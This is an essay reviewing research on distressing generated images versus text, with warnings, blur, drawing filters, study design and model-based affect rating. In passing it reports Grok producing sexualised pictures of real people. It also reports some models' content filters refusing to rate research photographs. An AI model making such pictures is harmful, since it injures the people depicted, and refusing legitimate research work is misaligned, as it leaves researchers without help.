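A developer could also start from the harm it wants to prevent and judge how upsetting an output is likely to be, based on what it depicts, who will probably see it, whether they asked for it, and whether it is a picture or text. A detailed written account of a child's death might then need more care than a drawing of a bandaged arm, and pictures would get stricter treatment only where the visual form makes the content more upsetting.

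This approach can catch harmful requests that a rule on gore would miss, such as a request for a birthday portrait that may devastate someone whose child has died. The developer could also give the medium more weight, without rewriting everything else, if better research showed that pictures leave twice as many intrusive memories as text.

The obvious objection is that models can't predict how people will feel. People with aphantasia may stay calm while reading a story that frightens others. A drawing of a crash that seems ordinary to one user can remind another of the worst day of their life. Many people in the self-harm survey said the effect can also depend on their mood that day, so even knowing a person well would not be enough to predict it.

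When OpenAI is unsure of a user's age, it assumes the user may be a teenager. The same approach would not work for trauma, because most people go through a potentially traumatic event at some point and a company can rarely rule one out for a particular user. The company would end up treating nearly everyone as a survivor or asking for medical histories that people have good reason to keep private.

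If a model worked out the likely effect separately for each request, its behaviour would also be erratic. OpenAI gives a similar reason for writing default rules, saying that deriving answers from general principles during a conversation is impractical and makes behaviour less predictable. A developer can instead estimate effects when it writes the rules. It might decide, for example, that models may draw serious injuries for adults who clearly ask for them, but not for someone who asked only how seat belts work. The user then gets a consistent answer, and the model can respond based on the request without predicting how the person will feel.

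On present evidence, the most defensible approach is probably to base limits on surprise, personal meaning and who else will see the output, all of which may matter a great deal. The difference in emotional effect between a picture and a vivid paragraph seems too small and uncertain to justify a stricter limit on every picture.

### Words that harm without upsetting anyone

Strict rules on pictures would be a mistake if they led a developer to think that text is safe. The Model Spec gives the example of a user who wants to build a spherical bomb and asks for its volume. The model should refuse to answer, even though the answer is a single number that would distress nobody. Constantin (2026), in *ChatGPT teen safety*, reports that OpenAI went further in October 2026 and announced tighter limits on practical weapons information for under-18s.

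Text can also persuade. OpenAI tells its models not to write a pamphlet that recruits young people to the Islamic State, even with a disclaimer, but lets them explain how such pamphlets work. An effective pamphlet would make its readers feel hopeful or important, so measuring their distress would not reveal the danger.

Other harm builds up over weeks, even if no single message is upsetting. In October 2025 OpenAI added a section to the Model Spec that discourages language likely to isolate people or make them rely emotionally on the model. A developer therefore needs rules on information, persuasion and dependence regardless of what it decides about distressing pictures, and those rules will mostly apply to text.

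### Whether adults may choose to be upset

People pay to see horror films, and some cry on purpose over old photographs. If an adult wants a disturbing picture and nobody else is involved, the likelihood that it will disturb them is a weak reason to refuse. OpenAI's general position is similar. Under the October 2026 Model Spec, as Mowshowitz describes it, the model should warn people about choices they may regret but not substitute its judgement for theirs. One of OpenAI's examples is an angry email the user may regret sending.

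However, an adult who chooses a subject hasn't agreed to every detail the model adds. People can also misjudge what they can handle. *OpenAI's NSFW policy*, a forum post by someone who has used models without any limits, reports that it was easy to overstep one's own boundaries and get hurt. That is one person's experience with adult chatbots, but the same could plausibly happen to anyone who keeps asking for a more intense version.

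A sensible response is to ask how explicit the picture should be, or to start with a milder version. This takes a few seconds and lets the user decide. Asking why they want the picture instead invites people to make up a respectable reason.

An adult can choose only for themselves. Their choice doesn't settle whether they may post the picture in a family group chat, or whether the person it shows would have agreed. The sexualised pictures that Grok made of real people were objectionable even if every user who asked for them enjoyed them.

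### Five requests in two media

A history teacher might ask a model for a trench scene just after a shell has landed. OpenAI's exception for history covers both text and images, and a refusal would give pupils a sanitized view of the war. But the teacher chose the material and the pupils didn't, and the age settings depend on the teacher's account. Pupils can also skim a handout more easily than they can avoid a picture projected on the wall. The model could therefore describe the wounds plainly in text but draw only the shell hole, the stretcher-bearers and a covered body, unless the teacher asks for more. A real photograph from an archive may serve the class better, because a generated "photograph" of the Somme looks like evidence but doesn't record the battle.

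An illustrator working on a horror story may want a picture of a monster feeding on its victim. The picture is meant to disturb people, and horror readers expect that, so a harmless monster would be a failure. The same limit can apply to the story and the illustration, but where the picture will appear matters more. On the cover, everyone in the shop can see it, including children, whereas the story and any pictures inside reach only people who choose to open the book. If the victim is the illustrator's real neighbour, the answer changes for both text and image, because the neighbour might reasonably take either one as a threat.

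A survivor of an assault may want to see it depicted, in order to understand what happened or to show someone else what they haven't been able to convey in words. A model can help them write their own account without adding to it, but a picture will inevitably add details, which the survivor may later mistake for memories.

This is the clearest case for treating a picture more strictly than text, mainly because the model has to invent details, not because pictures are more intense. It would be safer to help with the written account and offer to draw what came afterwards, such as a friend arriving. Someone working with a therapist might still have a good use for the original picture, as the two women who confronted a deepfake did, but a general-purpose chatbot usually can't verify that a therapist is involved.

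Suppose a parent asks a model for a picture of their dead child as an adult. Nothing in the request is violent, so a rule on gore would not apply in either medium. The parent may have imagined this adult for years, and the picture would replace a vague, changing idea with one particular face. The parent may find it comforting, unbearable or both. But a written description of the grown child's life may hurt as much as a portrait, and a chatbot that answers in the child's voice every evening could have a far stronger hold on the parent than a single picture.

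None of the experiments tested anything like this, so there is little basis for refusing. The model could tell the parent that the result might be painful and ask whether they want to go ahead, perhaps starting with a loose sketch before a realistic portrait. It should take at least as much care with a request to role-play the child in conversation.

If a person in crisis asks for a picture of self-harm, the model should refuse both to draw it and to describe it. The main danger is that the person will copy what they see or read, so the same rule should apply even if one medium is more upsetting than the other.

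How the model refuses matters because an image checker that only reports a policy violation leaves the person alone with the feeling that led to the request. The chatbot has to reply in words, ask whether they are safe and help them reach someone. In December 2025 OpenAI said ChatGPT was showing users local helplines. The checker also needs access to the earlier conversation, since a request for "a quiet bathroom" may look harmless on its own. If the person mainly wants to show someone how they feel, the model might later offer to draw that feeling without showing any injury, for example as a small figure under a very large wave.

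### When nobody asked for a picture

In all five requests, the person wanted the picture. But a chatbot with an image generator may also illustrate an answer without being asked. OpenAI lists image generation among the tools a model can use, and says the model typically decides which tools a task needs.

Suppose a worried parent asks what happens to a child without a seat belt in a crash at 50 kilometres an hour. A useful answer has to mention serious injuries. If the model adds a realistic picture of them, the parent sees something they didn't ask for and had no chance to refuse. The research on cigarette packets suggests the picture would make the answer more frightening, but the parent may already be frightened enough to act on the words alone.

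A separate rule for pictures is easy to justify here, even for someone who wants the same limits on requested text and pictures. The model should ask before adding a graphic picture. That takes one short question, and a parent who would find the picture useful can still have it. The model could add a plain diagram of how the belt holds the child without asking.

The model should also avoid adding upsetting details nobody asked for in writing, such as describing a dead child when the parent only wanted to know which seat to buy. But the parent did ask for words and can stop reading them, so the limit on unrequested pictures can reasonably be stricter.

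## Warnings, blurring and less realistic pictures

Instead of refusing a picture or simply showing it, a model can warn the user, cover the picture until they click, blur it, draw it as a sketch, or say what it will contain and ask whether to go ahead. Most research on these measures comes from social media and content moderation, where the picture already exists and the viewer didn't ask for it. Some of the measures work differently for someone who has just requested a crash scene.

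### Warnings before the picture

Content warnings, or trigger warnings, are meant to help people avoid upsetting material or prepare for it. *A Meta-Analysis of the Efficacy of Trigger Warnings* (Bridgland, Jones and Bellet, 2023) pooled the research and found little evidence that warnings do either. The effect sizes below come from a 2022 preprint of the analysis, as summarised by Life in Mind.

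People who got a warning were more anxious before they saw the material than people who didn't (d = 0.43, plausible range 0.09 to 0.77). Afterwards, the two groups were about equally upset (d = 0.02, plausible range −0.05 to 0.10), so any benefit is probably very small. The effect on avoidance was also close to zero (d = 0.06). In the published version, Bridgland and colleagues add that warnings sometimes made people more likely to look.

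The Association for Psychological Science's *Caution* reports nine studies on distress afterwards and five each on anxiety beforehand and on avoidance, so the result for distress is the most secure.

Better wording probably wouldn't help much. Heterodox Academy's *The Illusion of 'Following the Science' in the War Over Trigger Warnings* reports that vague and specific warnings had similar results. Nearly all the samples included trauma survivors, so the findings don't come only from people without trauma. Warnings may do little because they tell people they could be upset but not what to do about it. When researchers in one study asked people what came to mind on seeing a warning about their worst experience, most didn't mention a useful way of coping.

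Telling people how to cope with a picture may work better. Simister's (2024) doctoral thesis, *Beyond the blur*, found that participants were less distressed by unpleasant pictures when told to distract themselves or think about the picture differently. A chatbot could suggest that users remind themselves the scene is invented, but the experiments with "FAKE" labels on angry faces give little reason to expect this to help much.

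Warnings don't seem to deter many people in daily life either. For Flinders University's *Curiosity killed the trigger warning* (2025), 261 people aged 17 to 25 kept a diary for a week. Nearly 90% of those who saw a warning viewed the content anyway, saying they were curious. People with trauma histories or mental health concerns were no more likely than others to avoid it, according to PsyPost's *Trigger warnings spark curiosity more than caution, new research indicates*.

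But a warning can be worthwhile without making the average viewer less upset, because it helps people who would rather not look to avoid the picture. National Elf Service's *Trigger warnings*, written by researchers who work on suicide prevention, reports that many young people say they find warnings helpful and want them before content about self-harm. It also notes that the pooled studies covered mainly Western adults and measured reactions immediately, usually in a single session.

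More avoidance isn't always a good result, because avoiding reminders of a trauma tends to make PTSD worse. This gives survivors a reason to face reminders in treatment, but it doesn't justify a chatbot surprising them with one.

Someone who asks for a crash scene already knows it may be disturbing, so they learn nothing from a general warning, and it may make them more anxious. A warning is more useful if it mentions something they might not expect, such as a dead child in the back seat. Warnings may also help people the user later sends the picture to, but those people won't see a warning in the chat window if the user downloads only the picture.

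### Cover screens

Instagram blurs some pictures and covers them with a warning, and users can click to see them. In *Curiosity Disturbed the Cat* (Bridgland, Bellet and Takarangi, 2022), 80% to 85% of participants either said they would uncover such a picture or did so. Participants with more severe symptoms of problems such as depression were no more likely to leave it covered.

People might click once just to find out what these screens hide, so Simister, Bridgland and Takarangi (2024) showed people a series of them in *To look or not to look*. Most uncovered the first picture and many kept going. People with depression again held back no more than others.

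*A nervous wait* (Takarangi, Bridgland and Simister, 2023) then tested how the screens affect people's feelings. In the first of three studies, 263 people spent five minutes on a simulated Instagram feed. They came across about 20 screens on average and uncovered 71% of the pictures. Just over half uncovered every picture, and about 5% uncovered none. Those who uncovered more pictures tended to become slightly more anxious, but the correlation was weak (0.14).

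In the second study, 203 people saw screens but never the pictures underneath. Half saw the usual blur and warning, and half saw plain grey rectangles. Anxiety rose in the warning group (d = 0.39) and barely changed in the grey group (d = 0.02). Almost half of the grey group guessed that the rectangles hid something unpleasant, yet their anxiety didn't rise. The blur and the wording therefore seem to cause more anxiety than the belief alone that something unpleasant is hidden.

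The third study showed unpleasant pictures to 220 people. For half of them, a screen appeared for five seconds before each picture. Anxiety rose sharply in both groups, by similar amounts. This shows that screens don't help people prepare, but the study didn't test whether it helps to let people leave a picture covered, because participants didn't have that choice.

A cover protects people only if they leave it in place, and the person who asked for the picture will almost always remove it. In Simister's research, the reason people endorsed most strongly for uncovering pictures was wanting to know what was underneath. Someone who has written a prompt and waited for the result has even more reason to look.

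A cover could still be useful in a chatbot because it lets users choose when to look, which matters if they are on a train or have a child beside them. The cover also gives them a chance to stop before they have taken in most of the picture. A plain grey cover would serve both purposes as well as a blurred one and, judging by the second study, might cause less anxiety.

### Blurring and greyscale

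Content moderators have to judge what pictures show, so they can't protect themselves by leaving them all covered. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to make pictures less upsetting but still clear enough to judge.

Das, Dang and Lease (2020), in *Fast, Accurate, and Healthier*, had online workers moderate pictures using six designs. When the blur was fixed, stronger blur made workers less accurate. Letting them reveal the picture themselves, for example with a slider, reduced its emotional impact without making them slower or less accurate. People who used the slider ended the task in a more positive mood than people who saw ordinary pictures, while people with a fixed blur did not. Workers' control over the blur may therefore matter as much as how much it hides.

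*Testing Stylistic Interventions to Reduce Emotional Impact of Content Moderation Workers* (Karunakaran and Ramakrishan, 2019) tested greyscale and blurred pictures with moderators during their normal work. After two weeks with ordinary pictures, 76 moderators spent two weeks with greyscale ones and 37 with blurred ones. Greyscale improved positive mood, while blurring worsened it and frustrated the moderators. Neither changed negative mood, so greyscale did not make the moderators feel less distressed. Since everyone saw the ordinary pictures first, some of the improvement may have come from moderators expecting the change to help.

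More tightly controlled experiments have been less encouraging. In one, 309 online workers moderated disturbing pictures in colour, in greyscale or with a mild blur, without knowing that the format was meant to protect them. Anxiety and mood worsened by similar amounts in all three groups, and the groups had similar numbers of intrusive memories while reading neutral articles for five minutes afterwards. Participants in each group recognised an average of about 13.5 of the 14 clearest violations, so this level of blur didn't noticeably reduce accuracy.

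In a follow-up, 365 people chose their own format, and 70% picked ordinary colour pictures, often because they wanted to be accurate. Most of those who chose greyscale said it made the pictures less upsetting. But people who chose greyscale or blur became just as anxious as the others, and their intrusive memories were slightly more distressing (d = 0.31). This may be because more sensitive people chose these formats. The results also show that people can believe a filter protected them when their anxiety scores are no better than other people's.

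The blur may not have helped because viewers imagined what it hid. People who saw blurred pictures said they put a lot of effort into imagining the missing details, although nobody had asked them to. Blurring a picture may therefore leave viewers to picture the injury themselves, as readers do. The experiments didn't vary how much people imagined, so they can't confirm this explanation.

None of these experiments tested smaller pictures. A thumbnail hides fine detail without looking censored, so it may leave less for people to imagine, but that is a guess.

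The findings apply most directly to workers who review generated pictures. A user who asked for a picture usually wants to see it, and a fixed blur would spoil it. A slider that starts at full blur would be better for someone who is unsure, and is little trouble for everyone else.

### Drawings instead of photographs

An image model can also produce a sketch directly, without starting from a photograph. The best evidence for doing so comes from *Mitigating Viewer Impact from Disturbing Imagery using AI Filters* (Sarridis, Papadopoulou and colleagues, 2023). The *AI Filters* paper compared blurring with using AI to turn violent photographs into grey drawings, coloured drawings and Renaissance-style paintings. Most of the 107 participants were journalists, investigators and others who see such pictures at work.

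Participants first saw one picture for each filter and rated seven negative feelings from 1 to 5 for both the filtered and the original version. The grey drawing reduced the average rating from 2.16 to 1.50. Sarridis and colleagues call this a 30% reduction, but the lowest possible rating is 1, so the drop was more than half of the largest possible drop. With the drawing, 97% of participants could still tell what the picture showed, compared with 7% for the full blur.

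This part paired each filter with a different picture, so the results don't show which filter works best. In the next part, participants rated how disturbing they found four other pictures, each shown with all five filters.

| Version of the picture | How disturbing (1–5) |
|---|---|
| Grey drawing | 1.98 |
| Coloured drawing | 2.44 |
| Painting | 2.69 |
| Full blur | 3.00 |
| Blur over the disturbing part only | 3.37 |

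The grey drawing was clearly the least disturbing. The gap between the two drawings suggests that colour matters, though they may also have differed in other ways. One participant singled out red. Even the full blur was more disturbing than the painting. One participant complained that some filters remove information and "make you imagine whatever you want".

These results may exaggerate the benefit. Participants compared several versions of the same picture and could easily guess that the filters were meant to help. The people who chose greyscale in the moderation experiment also thought it had helped. However, a cartoon filter also reduced negative emotions in a test of ways to make videos easier for moderators, so the benefit of drawings may extend to video.

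A drawing can also be disturbing. The painting filter made some pictures harder to understand, and one participant found an injured figure more disturbing because it was so unclear. If a model draws a crash as a sketch, the sketch should be simple and clear.

Drawing the scene is easy to justify when the user hasn't specified a style. A pencil drawing of a trench may give a history teacher everything they need. Someone who asks for a photorealistic picture loses more if given a drawing, so the model should offer the drawing as an alternative instead of substituting it without telling them.

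A model can also show the crash from across the road, or show only the aftermath, with the woman already under a blanket. Sarridis and colleagues didn't test either approach. Their partial blur hid the worst part of the picture and still got the highest rating, but that doesn't necessarily count against hiding an injury in other ways. Viewers can tell that a blurred patch covers something terrible, while a blanket is a natural part of the scene. Distance probably makes injuries less upsetting because it hides detail.

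It could be harder to judge how upsetting a picture of the aftermath would be. A picture of the woman's daughter crying beside the road may stay with someone longer than a picture of a wound, so removing blood doesn't guarantee that a picture will be less upsetting.

### Describing the picture before drawing it

The model could also describe the picture to the user and ask whether to generate it. None of the experiments described here tested this with an image generator. The closest evidence comes from research that added descriptions to cover screens.

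In Simister's thesis, people uncovered pictures least often when the screen included a description of what was underneath. A description satisfies some of the curiosity that makes people look, whereas a general warning tends to increase it. This is consistent with the finding that vague and specific warnings have similar emotional effects, because a description can change whether people look without making the picture less upsetting to those who do.

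In the first experiment in *Adding brief content-related information to sensitive-content screens* (2024), screens with detailed descriptions made people more anxious than ordinary screens did, but screens with brief descriptions did not. In the second experiment, people could choose to uncover a single picture. Most did, and those who had read a brief description found the picture as distressing as those who hadn't.

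The result for detailed descriptions fits the evidence that people picture what they read. If a model describes the woman's wounds at length when asking permission, the description may cause the distress the question was meant to prevent. "An injured woman beside an overturned car, with some blood" is enough for most people to decide. The model can then offer a version without blood, or one seen from further away.

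People with aphantasia can also use the description to decide whether to look at the picture, but staying calm while reading is a poor guide to how they will feel when they see it.

The preview is useful only if the finished picture matches it, so a system would need to compare the two before showing the picture. If the system asks about every mildly unpleasant scene, people will probably start agreeing without reading. It makes more sense to ask when the request leaves a serious detail open. A user who has already specified the wounds and the camera angle doesn't need to be asked about them.

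For a requested picture, a brief description is probably more useful than a general warning because it gives the user something specific to accept or change. It may help by preventing an unwanted picture rather than by making a wanted one easier to look at.

| Measure | Evidence | Likely benefit | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| General warning | 12 pooled studies | Lets a minority opt out | More anxiety beforehand; no less distress afterwards |
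| Cover screen | Several social media experiments | Lets people choose when to look | Most people uncover the picture; the warning itself causes some anxiety |
| Fixed blur | Moderation experiments | No reliable emotional benefit | Strong blur hides the content and frustrates people |
| Adjustable blur | One moderation experiment | Better mood, with no loss of speed or accuracy | An extra step |
| Greyscale | Moderation experiments with mixed results | May improve positive mood | Loses colour information |
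| Simple drawing | One study of professionals, plus work on video | Less disturbing but still clear | Less realism and detail |
| Distance or aftermath | Not tested in these experiments | Fewer visible injuries | May leave out what the user needs |
| Brief description first | Cover-screen experiments, not image generators | Fewer unwanted pictures | An extra question; too much detail causes anxiety |

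## How to test the emotional effect of a policy

Developers already test how often their image models break the rules. In September 2026 OpenAI published results from testing ChatGPT Images 2.5 with prompts intended to produce forbidden pictures. With the Sunburst version, 83.1% of the prompts about violence and gore led to an acceptable picture, the system blocked 16.3%, and 0.64% led to a forbidden picture that got past all the checks. For prompts about self-harm, the share that got past the checks was 1.13%.

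The previous system let through 1.93% for violence and 1.51% for self-harm, but neither of Sunburst's improvements is statistically reliable. The test probably used 467 prompts about violence and 265 about self-harm, judging by the rounded rates, so each of Sunburst's rates may come from just three pictures. OpenAI also warns that its automated labels may contain errors.

### What violation rates miss

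These rates measure how often pictures break the policy, not how much they distress people. A forbidden picture counts once, however much it would upset a viewer. Some forbidden pictures, such as a fake photograph of a politician at a rally, might upset nobody. A permitted picture counts as safe even if it devastates the person who asked for it, as a portrait of a dead child might.

OpenAI says it now looks less at whether a picture matches a list of forbidden types and more at the risk of real harm. That is a better target, but the test still assesses the picture without asking viewers how it affects them. The scale Giakoumoglou and colleagues used for generated pictures has the same limitation. Its top level is for pictures "very likely to cause distress to the viewer", but raters had to guess how likely that was.

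People who label pictures for safety research often mention feelings that the labels leave out. In *Just a strange pic*, Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2025) asked 637 people to judge 1,000 generated pictures, each shown with its prompt. The annotators rated how harmful a picture was, said whether it was violent, sexual or biased, and could add comments.

Annotators mentioned fear more than any other emotion, 233 times in 5,372 comments. Nearly half of these mentions were about violent pictures, but the next largest group was about pictures judged not harmful. Annotators called distorted faces scary, and one wrote that a grotesque picture "gave me the chills". The form had no label for being frightened or upset, so these reactions appear only in the comments.

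The annotators' comments show that a picture can pass a safety check and still frighten someone. The 233 mentions can't be used to estimate how often generated pictures frighten people, because the prompts came from a collection meant to provoke bad output and a third of the annotators left no comments.

The annotators also rated harm to others higher than harm to themselves. On a scale from 0 to 4, men averaged 1.13 for others and 0.77 for themselves, and women averaged 1.21 and 0.98. A developer may therefore get higher ratings by asking testers how much a picture would upset "people" than by asking how much it upsets the testers themselves.

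Some distress is also too personal for any general label to cover. *What If Moderation Didn't Mean Suppression?* (2025) gives the example of content about babies, which is harmless to most people but can be very painful after a pregnancy loss. Between 10% and 20% of known pregnancies end in loss, so many users could react this way even when the model's output breaks no rules.

### Matching a picture to a paragraph

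A test of distress should compare pairs of outputs that differ, as far as possible, only in medium. Researchers could write 60 requests, on subjects ranging from a flooded kitchen to a fatal crash, and list the facts that each output must convey. For the crash, the list might include one car on its roof and a woman lying beside the road, alive, with a deep cut on her forehead. One model would then write a paragraph from each list, and another would draw a picture from the same list.

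To check that the two versions match, the researchers show each person only one of them and ask what happened, who is hurt and how badly. If readers think the woman survived and viewers think she died, the researchers redo the pair or drop it. Without this check, the test could repeat the problem with the injured fawn, where readers learned more from the passage than viewers did from the photograph.

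Some differences will remain. The picture has to give the woman a face, and the paragraph could mention that she was driving to her daughter's wedding. The researchers can forbid such additions, but the paragraph will then be flatter than what a good model normally writes, so it makes sense to test an ordinary paragraph as well. The developer can learn more about its product from the ordinary paragraph, though the matched one is better evidence about the medium.

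A large set of requests keeps one unusually horrible picture from determining the result. The researchers should also generate several pictures from each request, since an image model rarely draws the same scene twice.

### Why the policy's benefit has to differ

The researchers then randomly assign each viewer to one of four groups. Two groups get pictures and two get text. Within each medium, one group gets the model's ordinary output and the other gets output produced under the policy, which might have the model briefly describe the scene and offer a milder version before showing anything.

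The benefit of the policy is the distress it prevents:

benefit = distress with ordinary output − distress under the policy.

Suppose (the figures are invented) that the groups have these average distress scores out of 100:

| Medium | Ordinary output | Under the policy | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures | 50 | 40 | 10 |
| Text | 42 | 32 | 10 |

Pictures are more upsetting than text here, so premise 2 is true. But the policy helps readers as much as it helps viewers, so the developer has a reason to apply it to both. If the text score under the policy were 41 instead of 32, readers would benefit by only 1 point, and the developer would have a reason to apply the policy to pictures alone.

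The case for separate rules therefore depends on how much the policy's benefits and its drawbacks for users differ between pictures and text. An experiment that compares only ordinary pictures with ordinary text can't measure either difference.

The researchers also have to compare everyone they assigned, including people who decline to look at the picture. If sensitive people decline and the researchers leave them out, the remaining viewers will seem calmer even if the policy did nothing for them.

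Participants should have a reason to want the output. They could choose a scene from a list for a story or lesson, and researchers could randomly assign them to receive it as a picture or a paragraph. This would resemble using a chatbot more than viewing a series of unexplained pictures does, though participants still wouldn't be asking about their own lives.

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) randomly assigned participants to use a chatbot through text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and tracked outcomes such as loneliness and emotional dependence. Voice had better results when the study adjusted for time spent with the chatbot, but the advantage disappeared with longer daily use. A test in which people see one picture could similarly miss the effects of generating pictures for hours.

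The adjustment for time needs care because the medium can affect how long people stay. If pictures upset people so much that they leave early, comparing only people who stayed equally long would hide part of the harm. Novelty can also distort the comparison. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) reports that nearly 70% of participants had never used ChatGPT's voice mode before the study. Many people may also have little experience of generating disturbing pictures, so researchers should ask participants about their experience.

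### Measuring distress now and for a week afterwards

Participants would fill in the state anxiety questionnaire immediately before and after seeing the output, and also rate how upset they feel. Most would see only one or a few distressing scenes, so the questionnaire may not detect much, given that it took 100 descriptions for scores to change by five points. A direct question about the scene is probably more sensitive, but it makes the purpose of the study easier to guess.

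Participants would keep the usual diary for the next week, recording both images and thoughts. Daniels and colleagues sent their participants a daily link and also asked them to rate the tension each memory caused from 0 to 10, which would be useful here too. The person who checks each entry against the original scene shouldn't know which medium the participant was given.

Lau-Zhu and colleagues recommend explaining in advance what counts as an intrusive memory. Participants also need to know that having none is fine, or they may report some to be helpful. Any test of how well they remember the scene should come after the diary week, because deliberately recalling a scene can change how often it intrudes.

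Using stills to provoke memories in the laboratory would be unfair, because a still would show one group something it had already seen and the other group something new. The sound of traffic would be a fairer reminder of a crash. Even so, the diary should be the main measure, because the provocation task and the diary gave conflicting results in the study by Daniels and colleagues.

To detect lasting harm, the researchers should contact all participants again after a month and offer help to anyone who still has distressing memories. They should also decide before the study which result matters most, because with two media, two policies and half a dozen measures, at least one result is likely to look significant by chance.

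### How many people the test needs

The virtual reality experiment by Schweizer and colleagues gives a rough basis for planning. Its two groups differed by 0.93 intrusive images (2.28 against 1.35, d ≈ 0.48), with standard deviations of 2.36 and 1.34.

Researchers usually aim for 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a difference of the expected size if it exists. With two separate groups of equal size and the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, the number of people in each group is

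n = 7.85 × (2.36² + 1.34²) / 0.93² ≈ 67.

This is slightly more than the original groups had, but probably too few for still pictures, which are less immersive. If the gap were half as large, each group would need four times as many people, because the formula divides by the square of the gap.

A week-long diary may also produce more varied counts than a one-day diary. Among the listeners in the study by Daniels and colleagues, the standard deviation was 3.54 memories. With that spread in both groups, detecting a difference of one memory a week would take about 197 people per group.

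Testing whether the policy's benefit differs by medium requires even more people, because chance affects four estimated averages instead of two. To detect a gap of the same size with the same spreads, each group must be twice as large, and there are twice as many groups.

The gap is also likely to be smaller. If the policy prevents a third of intrusive images in both media, it prevents 0.76 images per viewer and 0.45 per reader, a difference of 0.31.

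| What the test has to detect | Gap in intrusive images | People per group | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| More images after pictures than after text | 0.93 | 67 | 134 |
| The same difference, half as large | 0.465 | 268 | 536 |
| A larger benefit for pictures | 0.93 | 134 | 536 |
| A larger benefit for pictures, if the policy prevents a third in both media | 0.31 | about 1,200 | about 4,800 |

The last row also shows why the researchers have to define "a larger benefit". The policy prevents the same proportion of images in both media, but a larger number in viewers than in readers. The number prevented is more useful for setting rules, because a developer has to weigh it against the number of people the policy inconveniences.

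Counts of intrusive memories are very uneven, so these figures are approximate and the final analysis needs a method suited to such counts. The researchers also have to recruit extra people to replace those who stop filling in the diary.

Showing each person both media would reduce the number of participants needed. If the number of intrusive images a person has after one scene correlates at 0.5 with the number they have after another, about 39 people would be enough instead of the original 134. But distress from one scene could carry over to the next, and participants would quickly realize that the study was about pictures and text.

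Detecting severe reactions requires a much larger study. If 300 people see a picture and none reacts severely, the true rate could still be about 1%, because at that rate there would be about a 5% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of seeing no cases. If a million people saw such pictures, a 1% rate would mean about 10,000 severe reactions. To rule out a rate above 1 in 10,000 with the same confidence, about 30,000 people would have to see the picture without a severe reaction.

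A small study that finds no difference between the benefits isn't good evidence for a single rule. Researchers should decide beforehand what difference would be too small to matter, then check whether the results rule out anything larger.

### Showing people distressing material on purpose

Ethics committees often worry that research on trauma will harm participants. In a thesis at Flinders University, Stirling compared people who watched an eight-minute rape scene from the film *The Accused* with people who watched an Olympic figure skater win gold or did memory tasks. The study had 137 participants and also appeared as *No more than discomfort* (2021).

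On a questionnaire about taking part, people reported more negative emotion from the filmed rape scene than from the other tasks, but on average they leaned towards disagreeing with statements such as "This study was emotionally exhausting". They rated the experience as no worse than everyday stressors. On a separate mood scale, the memory tasks worsened mood about as much as the film did.

The study provides less evidence about the people most at risk. People were asked on the consent form not to take part if they expected the film to affect them badly or had been victims of sexual or physical violence. Three people stopped watching and left, so their reactions are missing from the averages. Stirling adds that some people who left similar studies said they felt more upset than the warnings had led them to expect.

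Research with trauma survivors is fairly reassuring, but most of it involved asking them questions. Stirling cites a 2015 meta-analysis led by Jaffe in which survivors found trauma research somewhat more distressing than other participants did (g = 0.31), though average distress in both groups was below the midpoint of the scale. Answering questions about an assault is different from seeing a realistic picture of one, so the result doesn't show how distressing a picture would be.

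Lau-Zhu and colleagues recommend using the mildest trauma film that still produces some intrusive memories. The same advice makes sense for generated pictures. Researchers could start with moderate scenes and a small group, then move on to more disturbing scenes only if reactions stay mild. Participants should be able to stop at any time and keep their full payment, and a clinician should be available throughout the study and the diary week.

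The study also needs stopping rules that don't depend on how much the researchers want to continue. For example, an independent clinician could pause it after one psychiatric emergency, or if more than a set number of people are still very upset the next day. The results have to include people who stop early, because wanting to get away from a picture is evidence about its effect.

Informed consent makes some policies harder to test. Researchers must tell all participants beforehand that they may see injuries or death, so a warning from the chatbot would be the second one they get. Researchers can preserve some surprise by mixing in harmless scenes and not saying which request will lead to a graphic picture. But they can't ethically recreate the shock of someone who never agreed to the risk, asks for a picture of an empty street, and gets one with a body in it.

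Screening protects participants, but Daniels and colleagues suspect that excluding 120 of 256 people left an unusually resilient group. They ask future researchers to reconsider whether such strict exclusions are ethically necessary. A sensible next step would be a separate study of crash survivors, with milder scenes, clinicians present and no pictures resembling their own accidents.

Researchers shouldn't run trials on some questions. They shouldn't show graphic self-harm to people at risk of copying it, or make sexualized pictures of participants to see how they react. The arguments against such pictures are strong enough without an experiment.

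### Using models to predict how people feel

Models could reduce the number of people who have to look at distressing pictures. In *Large Language Models are Highly Aligned with Human Ratings of Emotional Stimuli*, Ogg, Ashcraft and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o to rate a large set of research photographs. Its ratings of how pleasant the pictures were closely followed the human averages (a correlation of 0.89), and its ratings of arousal followed them fairly well (0.81).

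However, GPT-4o's ratings varied less across repeated runs than ratings varied between people. A policy on distress has to consider the people who react most strongly, and a judge that gives nearly the same answer every time doesn't capture their reactions. Ogg and colleagues also left out pictures that triggered a model's content filter, and these may have included some of the most graphic ones.

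*Visual Affect Analysis* (Nowicki, Marciniak et al., 2026) tested 16 models on three sets of pictures, one of them AI-generated. The better models predicted human ratings of disgust, fear and sadness well, but were much less accurate on arousal. On the generated pictures, the average correlation for arousal was only 0.44. Part of the problem is that the human ratings were inconsistent, with two halves of the same group of raters agreeing at only 0.69.

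The models also tended to overestimate how strongly people would respond, which a correlation can't show. If people rate three pictures 2, 3 and 4 for fear and a model rates them 4, 5 and 6, the correlation is perfect, although every model score is 2 points too high. A developer that restricted pictures rated 5 or higher would restrict two of them using the model's ratings and none using people's ratings.

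Filters are becoming less of an obstacle to using models to rate pictures. Gemini 2.5 Flash refused to rate 88 of the pictures and GPT-4.1 refused 34, but three newer models rated them all. Nowicki and colleagues conclude that models can help researchers screen pictures in advance but can't replace human ratings of intensity.

Predicting how a particular group will react is much harder than predicting the average reaction. In *Characterizing Age-Conditioned Affective Reasoning in Vision-Language Models*, Ridoy, Wasi and colleagues (2026) had 17 models rate 900 photographs, sometimes as a young adult and sometimes as an older one. They compared how the models' ratings changed with ratings from 822 people of different ages. The models predicted average pleasantness about as well as in earlier studies, but they barely predicted which pictures older and younger people would rate differently.

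After adjusting for how pleasant each picture was overall, the correlations with the real age differences ranged from −0.03 to 0.09. Because the human ratings were noisy, even a perfect model could have reached only about 0.6. On 54 pictures that people found pleasant but that were flagged as "sensitive", the models' ratings fell by an average of 0.85 points when they answered as an older person. Real older participants rated these pictures 0.44 points higher than younger ones did.

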